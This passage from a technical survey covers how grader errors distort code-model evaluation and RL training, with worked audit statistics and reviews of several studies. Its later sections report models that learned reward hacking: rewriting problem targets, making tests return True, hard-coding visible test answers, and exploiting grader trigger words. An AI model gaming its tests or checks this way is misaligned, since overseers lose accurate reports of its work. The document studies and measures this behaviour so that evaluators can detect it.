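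Hiding the verdicts in step 4 matters because seeing them can influence the auditor. The labeling form in the recommender study above displayed the judge's verdict, a weakness acknowledged in the paper.

The next table applies the procedure to invented numbers. Each model wrote 1,000 programs, and the evaluation grader gives the same pass rates as before, 44% and 52.5%. The auditors checked 100 programs from each large group and every program in each small group.

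| Evaluation grader | Stricter grader | Programs before RL | Correct in audit | Programs after RL | Correct in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 380 | 95 of 100 | 455 | 94 of 100 |
| pass | fail | 60 | 18 of 60 | 70 | 21 of 70 |
| fail | pass | 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 | 16 of 20 |
| fail | fail | 540 | 1 of 100 | 455 | 2 of 100 |

Before RL, the estimated number of correct programs is 361 + 18 + 16 + 5 = 400. After RL it is 428 + 21 + 16 + 9 = 474. The true gain is therefore about 7.3 points instead of 8.5, and errors fell by 12% instead of 15%. The evaluation grader accepted about 95% of correct programs both times, but its false-accept rate rose from 10% to 14.5%.

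Putting these rates into the correction formula would give the same 400 and 474, so an evaluator with a full audit doesn't need the formula. It is useful when *s* and *f* come from another source, such as running the grader on programs already known to be correct or wrong. The weighted audit also avoids dividing by *s* − *f*, so a weak grader makes its estimates less precise but doesn't produce impossible values.

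The weights in step 5 are essential because the sample contains far too many of the programs on which the graders disagreed. Without the weights, pooling the 280 audited programs from before RL would give an *s* of 87% and an *f* of 31%.

Auditing only the programs on which the graders disagree saves effort but misses the mistakes they share. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, warns against this for the same reason in its guidance on diagnostic studies. It knows of no valid way to estimate a test's mistake rates from the disagreements alone. In the example, about 19 of the first model's 380 programs that passed both graders were wrong. Treating them as correct would lower the estimate of *f* from 10% to 7%.

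### How many programs to audit

Only the groups that the auditors sampled add uncertainty, since they checked the small groups completely. Take a group of *N* programs of which they check *n* and find a share *a* correct. The variance of the estimated number of correct programs is:

N² × a (1 − a) / n × (1 − n/N)

These variances add up to about 197 for the four large groups in the table. The standard error of the gain is the square root of that sum, 14 programs, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 27.5 programs, or 2.8 points. The table shows how the interval depends on the size of the audit, assuming the shares of correct programs stay the same.

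| Checked per large group | Programs checked in total | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 370 | 3.2 to 11.5 points |
| 100 | 570 | 4.6 to 10.1 points |
| 200 | 970 | 5.7 to 9.0 points |

The smallest of these audits is enough to show that the model improved. Checking 100 programs from each large group gives a fall in errors of roughly 8% to 17%. That range includes the uncorrected 15%, so the evaluator would need a larger audit to show that the grader had exaggerated the improvement, and even 970 programs might not be enough. If the true gain were two points, an audit of 570 programs couldn't reliably distinguish improvement from none.

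The formula understates the uncertainty when auditors find only one or two exceptions. One correct program in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of up to 5.4%. In the group of 540 that failed both graders, that means up to 29 correct programs rather than 5. An exact binomial interval is safer for such groups.

It makes sense to label a small pilot sample first, then label more outputs where doing so reduces the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, and use the first estimates of the mistake rates to decide how many more of each to label. In the example, the programs that passed both graders should get the most additional labelling because they contribute about 70% of the variance.

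These intervals describe only the programs the models wrote. To include uncertainty from the choice of problems, an evaluator can extend the bootstrap from the previous section. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that looks for similar pairs in peer reviews. It redraws the reviewed papers 10,000 times, and each time also redraws the classifier's mistake rates to reflect the uncertainty from estimating them on a small labelled set. For code, the evaluator would redraw the problems and repeat the audit calculation with redrawn labels. Measuring variation between training runs would still require several seeds.

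### When the stricter grader is wrong

The stricter grader makes mistakes too, so a lower score under it doesn't prove that the first grader was too generous, and its verdicts can't be treated as the truth. Zhang audited MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger suite, and could confirm errors in only about half of them (see the next section).

A broken grader can appear strict. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran several existing checkers on deliberately faulty answers. One checker, the structured-data validator jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty answers, for a false-accept rate of zero. But it had failed to parse any of them, and the set contained no correct answers that could have exposed the problem.

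In the worked example, the stricter grader's pass rates of 40% and 47.5% almost exactly match the audited figures, but only by coincidence. Before RL, it accepted about 23 wrong programs and rejected about 23 correct ones, so the mistakes canceled out. The procedure uses the second grader to show auditors where to look, because programs that pass one grader and fail the other are the most likely to have a wrong verdict.

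The auditors need better evidence than either grader provides. For a contest problem, they can use the official judge or compare the program's output with that of several independent correct solutions on valid inputs. For a software fix, they can test the program against each requirement in the issue. It helps to write down the rules first, including whether a slow program counts as wrong, and to have two people independently check some of the programs.

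If no trusted standard exists, the FDA recommends reporting how often the two tests agree and avoiding terms that imply accuracy. Latent class models can estimate mistake rates from the pattern of agreement among several tests, even when the correct results are unknown. However, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, notes that different versions of these models can fit the same data well but give different mistake rates.

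Test suites often share the same errors. If two suites take their expected outputs from the same faulty reference solution, both will reject the same correct programs, and comparing their results won't reveal the fault. Language models used as graders have a similar problem. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Adding a third grader of the same kind is therefore unlikely to replace an audit.

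### Programs that nobody can classify

Some programs will remain unclassified, usually because the task description can be read in more than one way. There can be many of them. Researchers who examined a set of SWE-bench patches by hand couldn't classify most of them.

Leaving out the programs that auditors couldn't classify can bias the result, since they probably differ from the rest. As with programs that never get a verdict, an evaluator can calculate the result twice, counting them all as correct and then all as wrong. The FDA also suggests this for unclear medical results. A comparison of two models needs two more calculations, which count the unclear programs as correct for one model and wrong for the other, and then the reverse.

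Suppose that, among the programs that passed only the evaluation grader, 10 of those counted as wrong before RL and 20 of those counted as wrong after RL were undecided. The gain is 7.3 points, as above, if all 30 are wrong, and 8.3 if all 30 are correct. It is 6.3 if only the 10 from before RL are correct, and 9.3 if only the 20 from after RL are correct. The gain is therefore between 6.3 and 9.3 points, before adding the uncertainty from sampling. If the auditors only sampled a group that contains undecided programs, the evaluator also has to scale the number of undecided programs up to the whole group.

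When auditors can't decide whether many of the programs for a problem are correct, the evaluator can clarify what counts as correct and have auditors recheck the programs, or drop the problem for both models. The evaluator should make this decision before anyone looks at which model it favours.

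## When the model is trained against a flawed grader

The corrections above address the grader's use in measuring errors. During RL, the reward grader also determines which programs the model becomes more likely to write, so its mistakes can affect what the model learns. Training may therefore lower the real error rate, or it may only teach the model to write wrong programs that the grader accepts.

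### Why a test suite repeats its mistakes

A fixed test suite gives the same program the same verdict every time, apart from timing effects. If a model in training wrote ChatGPT's faulty `common`, HumanEval's tests would reward it every time. Much of the research on faulty rewards instead assumes that the grader's errors occur at random on each verdict.

Random grading errors and errors from a fixed test suite can have the same false-accept rate but reward wrong programs differently. Consider the case where a grader accepts 10% of wrong programs and a model writes one particular wrong program 100 times during training. If the errors are random, that program receives the reward about 10 times, while a correct program receives it nearly every time. If the errors come from a fixed suite, a tenth of wrong programs receive the reward every time, just as correct ones do, and the rest never receive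 it.

GRPO gives a false accept the same score as a correct program in the same group. If a group of eight contains three correct programs, one false accept and four failures, the four passing programs each score +1 and the failures each score −1. If the group contains two false accepts and no correct program, the false accepts each score +1.73 and the other six each score −0.58, so training pushes the model only towards wrong programs.

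### The MBPP experiment

To test how much a flawed grader harms a model in practice, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open code model, on 250 MBPP tasks with one of two reward graders. One grader used MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, which the makers of HumanEval+ generated. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the 400 GRPO steps and the five seeds per grader. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis and the size of a meaningful loss before seeing the results.

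The original tests were clearly the more generous. Of the programs that the models wrote while training on them, 50.0% passed both suites and another 8.8% passed only the original tests, so 58.8% earned the reward. Models training on the extra tests earned it for 50.4% of their programs. The difference is 8.37 percentage points. (The paper once describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs, but it fits the other figures only as a share of all programs.)

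Zhang then tested whether the models' real ability differed by having them write eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and grading all the programs with the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their lead was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5. Five other ways of calculating the bound also gave results below the limit, the highest being 1.07.

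Training on the original tests lowered real errors. With either grader, pass rates rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. But reporting the training reward as the result would have overstated the models' ability. On the training tasks, the strict error rate was 41.2% under the original tests and 50.0% when the same programs also had to pass the extra tests.

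These small gains also limit what the experiment can show, because even a poor grader had little improvement to reduce. Training improved the models by roughly two points across the 292 tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

### How many disputed programs were really wrong

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones isn't necessarily wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang collected 2,821 such disputed programs from the Qwen runs and classified all of them under written rules. The rules set aside programs that failed for four reasons other than a bug:

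- an extra test rejected correct code;
- the test input broke the task's own rules;
- the program followed a different convention from the one the test expected;
- the program ran into a time or memory limit.

The first version of the rules left 68.84% of the disputed programs in the "wrong" group. Later versions covered more faults in the tests, and the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. New rules could only move programs out of this group, so refining them weakened the paper's more striking claim. Without these exclusions, the count would have been 2,694, about twice as high.

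The final share has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the disputed programs cluster on certain tasks. If every task counts equally, the average share of wrong programs is 81%. This means the disputed programs were usually wrong on most tasks, and a few tasks with many disputed programs and faulty extra tests probably lower the overall share.

The labels depend on one person's rulings, although language models helped with the analysis and cross-checked it. Two earlier attempts to validate the labels on small samples failed. In one, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. Zhang then classified every program instead of sampling.

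About 15% of the rewarded programs were disputed, and roughly half of those were wrong. So around 7% of the rewards from the original tests went to wrong programs, a precision of about 93%.

### Errors that predate training

Disputed programs made up 14.5% of the rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. That share should have grown more if the model had learned to exploit the weak tests. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that the audit classified as wrong all differed, so the model had not settled on a single trick. A search for typical signs of deliberate gaming found none.

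The same mistakes appeared in models without this training. Zhang sampled new programs from three such models and kept the ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among those from the trained models (7 of 11 with another way of averaging). This suggests that the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made.

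A check that takes little compute can predict before training which tasks will have false accepts. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that were disputed. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all disputed rewards.

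GRPO still had some opportunity to reinforce these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was disputed. The experiment found no growth in this share either.

### The replications and their limits

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, after fixing the criteria for success in advance.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
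|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed programs classified as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation with the check before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Disputed share of rewards, flagged tasks minus others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

The upper bound on the held-out loss was below 1.5 points for all three models on the MBPP and HumanEval tasks combined, but not for Llama on the MBPP tasks alone. Llama's 62.8% is also less reliable than the other shares because its programs received the least thorough audit.

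An average over all tasks could hide harm on the tasks with weak tests. For Qwen, models trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind on the 47 held-out tasks that the check flagged, but for the DeepSeek model, they ended 1.4 points ahead on its flagged tasks. The Qwen result therefore didn't replicate, and Zhang treats it as exploratory.

Longer runs of 800 steps, with three seeds for each of the two additional models, showed no growth in false accepts. This is fairly strong evidence against growth in the DeepSeek model, but for Llama the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

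All of these results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short Python functions. A larger model may find weaknesses in the grader that these models did not, and longer programs have more places where the tests can miss a bug. The longer training runs also reused the same 250 tasks.

### Training on contest problems

On harder problems, He and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In the Qwen3-4B experiment mentioned earlier, one run used TACO's tests as the reward and the other used HardTests. They picked the version with the highest validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and tested both on 105 LiveCodeBench problems in C++.

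| | pass@1 | Strict error rate | pass@10 | Problems solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.48% | 61.52% | 56.19% | 59 |
| RL with TACO tests | 36.95% | 63.05% | 57.14% | 60 |
| RL with HardTests | 39.42% | 60.58% | 64.76% | 68 |

Training with TACO's tests raised the strict error rate, and training with HardTests lowered it, but the changes are small. On 105 problems, the pass@1 gain of 0.94 points with HardTests amounts to about one more problem solved. The two trained models differ by 2.5 points, or between two and three problems. The paper gives one figure for each suite and no interval. In Chambon and colleagues' experiments, variation between training runs alone could produce differences of up to 1.6 points.

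The pass@10 result is stronger, as the HardTests model solved eight more problems than the TACO model. Its strength depends on how many problems only one of the models solved. If the HardTests model alone solved 12 and the TACO model alone solved 4, the 95% interval for the HardTests model's lead would be about 0.3 to 14.9 points. If those counts were 13 and 5, the interval would include zero.

Even if the difference is real, false accepts may not explain all of it. In the earlier comparison with official verdicts, TACO's tests also rejected more than a fifth of the correct programs, while HardTests rejected less than a tenth. Training on TACO's tests therefore penalizes correct programs more often.

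He and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to 4,989 problems. Its pass@1 was 36.0% after training only on answers that passed HardTests and 34.0% after training only on answers that failed. The gap was larger for pass@10, at 60.0% and 54.9%. Both versions had a lower pass@1 than the original model. The difference in pass@1 amounts to only about two of the 105 evaluation problems, so the evaluation set is probably too small to measure the effect of moderately better tests.

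### Studies of random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP while deliberately corrupting some rewards. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result in its group of programs. They measured the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, with a penalty for answers without a code block.

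Without corruption, the trained model scored 0.890. Its score stayed within one point of that at the tested corruption rates up to 20% and was two points lower at 30%. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. (Both Zhang and Gupta and Joshi cite a limit of 15%, probably from an earlier version of the study.) The uncertainty is considerable. At 20% corruption, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

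Reversing a whole group does limited damage because it simply flips the sign of every GRPO score. If this happens with probability *e*, the average push on the model, before GRPO limits the size of any update, is:

average push = (1 − 2e) × push without errors

The training signal keeps 60% of its strength at 20% corruption and 40% at 30% corruption. It still points in the right direction on average, so the model mainly learns more slowly. Reversing the results of individual programs did more harm because it changed their ranking within the group. With only 10% of results reversed, the best score was 3.6 points lower than without corruption.

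Plesner and colleagues also never altered the penalty for a missing code block. Many early answers ran out of space before the model had finished, so some of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer, which the corruption did not affect.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors stop a model from learning at all. With *s* and *f* again standing for the shares of correct and wrong programs that the grader accepts, and *σ* for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO scores of correct and wrong programs differ by:

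score gap = (s − f) / σ

Suppose half of the model's programs are correct. A perfect grader gives a gap of 2. The gap falls to 1.70 if the grader accepts correct programs at a rate *s* of 0.95 and wrong ones at a rate *f* of 0.10, and to 0.60 if those rates are 0.65 and 0.35. When the two rates are equal, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness. If the grader accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same threshold at equal rates.

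According to this theory, a model trained above the threshold eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect grader. But real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that with a score gap factor, s − f, of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most of the grader's errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% without errors.

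### Why these results don't settle the matter

The threshold depends on average accept rates, and a fixed test suite can have good averages while misjudging particular programs every time. HumanEval's tests may reject most wrong versions of `common`, but they accept ChatGPT's wrong version as reliably as a correct one. The two versions get the same score, and more training doesn't help because no test in the suite distinguishes them. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots of this kind.

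In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built persistent errors into a grader. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with a perfect grader raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. In some runs, the flawed grader also accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and in others it also accepted answers close to the right one.

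The results depended on what the model had to do to trigger the grader's mistake. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with the perfect grader. The model opened its answers with the word and otherwise mostly calculated as before. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, so the reward reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

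The number of mistakes a grader made at the start did not reliably predict how much it harmed the model. When the grader accepted close answers on either side of the right one, the model's accuracy plateaued. A grader that accepted them on only one side made fewer false accepts at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low. Persistent false rejects were much less harmful. The model that learned to answer in Chinese, described in the previous section, was part of this study, and its accuracy recovered.

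Using a perfect grader on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the loss in the runs that had reached a plateau, but the runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step.

These errors differ from the ones in MBPP in how often they earn a reward. A model that learned to write "Certainly" earned the reward on every problem, so training reinforced the habit at almost every step. The bug in ChatGPT's `common` earns a reward only on problems where the order of a list matters and the tests happen to miss the bug, so training reinforces it only when such a problem comes up.

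Faulty answer keys in mathematics are a closer parallel, since each error affects only one question. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. But a wrong key also rejects every correct answer, so it should do more harm than a weak test suite.

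### Rewarding the share of tests passed

Some developers use the share of tests passed as the reward instead of an all-or-nothing score. On hard problems, this lets GRPO compare the programs in a group even if none of them passes every test, but it also rewards wrong programs by design.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares the two rewards over 768 training steps. The comparison includes three models and a second RL method, RLOO, which measures each reward against the average of the others in its group without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows average results across 403 held-out problems.

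| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit raised pass@1 in only one of the four comparisons, by 0.3 points, and lowered pass@16 in all of them. It sped up the early part of the first run, but the advantage disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 steps.

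The problem is that passing more tests doesn't always mean a program is closer to being correct. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "No" can pass half the tests, while one with the right method and a single reversed condition may pass none. If no program in the group is correct, partial credit pushes the model towards always printing "No". The researchers also found that partly correct programs in the same group can push the model in different directions, so that much of the effect cancels out. A lack of intermediate scores doesn't explain the result, since 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal contained at least three different scores.

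### Deliberate gaming of the tests

Most of the wrong programs discussed so far were attempts at the task that contained a bug. A model can also earn the reward without attempting the task, for example by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in a simple number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. A separate check against the original problem shows whether the model found a solution.

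With RL alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 60.7% of problems, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six improved at the game itself.

Cheating became more common when the researchers fine-tuned models before RL on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems, almost always by making the test return True, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems. Keeping every solution that passes the tests also let wrong fixes into SWE-smith's training data.

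The behavior carried over to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They used a language model to flag programs that copied answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the visible tests, it flagged 4% before any of this training and 41% afterwards.

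Hidden tests expose this kind of cheating because a program that stores the visible answers will usually fail on other inputs. Failing them doesn't prove cheating, since ChatGPT's `common` would also pass a few visible tests and fail a hidden one. An evaluator can count the programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones, before and after RL, and then read a sample to see how many just have ordinary bugs. If the model can edit files, the grader also needs a copy of the tests that the model can't change.

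### When the quality of the tests matters

He et al. conclude that test quality matters significantly for RL. Zhang concludes that, for small models, better tests mostly correct the measurement and add little ability. Zhang's conclusion has better support within its own setting, with five runs per grader, almost three times as many test problems and a limit fixed in advance. But that setting is narrow, and several conditions could make the tests matter more.

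One factor is how often the tests are wrong. By the estimate above, about 93% of the rewards from MBPP's original tests went to programs without a confirmed bug. When a small model attempted the hardest contest problems, only 18% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. These figures come from different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that weak tests do more harm on hard problems, where correct programs are rare and most of the reward can go to incorrect ones. The gain that Ruan and colleagues found from training on tougher tests is consistent with this.

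However, better tests don't always help on contest problems. Zheng and colleagues compared short test inputs with the full set and found that the full set changed which mistakes the model made but not its overall pass@1.

How far the model can exploit a flaw in the grader probably matters more than how common the flaw is. Gupta and Joshi draw this conclusion from 58 studies. Bugs that happen to pass on individual tasks seem to do limited harm, but a trick that works on every problem can ruin the model even if it is rare at first. Language models used as graders may be especially vulnerable. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model as the grader instead of running tests, the trained model's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the grader's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the score on real tests reached 0.871. Each result comes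 from a single run.

Larger models may also be better at finding such tricks, and longer training gives them more time to do so. None of these experiments compares weak and strong tests on hard problems with a large model, several seeds and enough held-out problems to detect a difference of one or two points. So the small effect on MBPP is weak evidence about the large models and difficult tasks that developers now use RL on.
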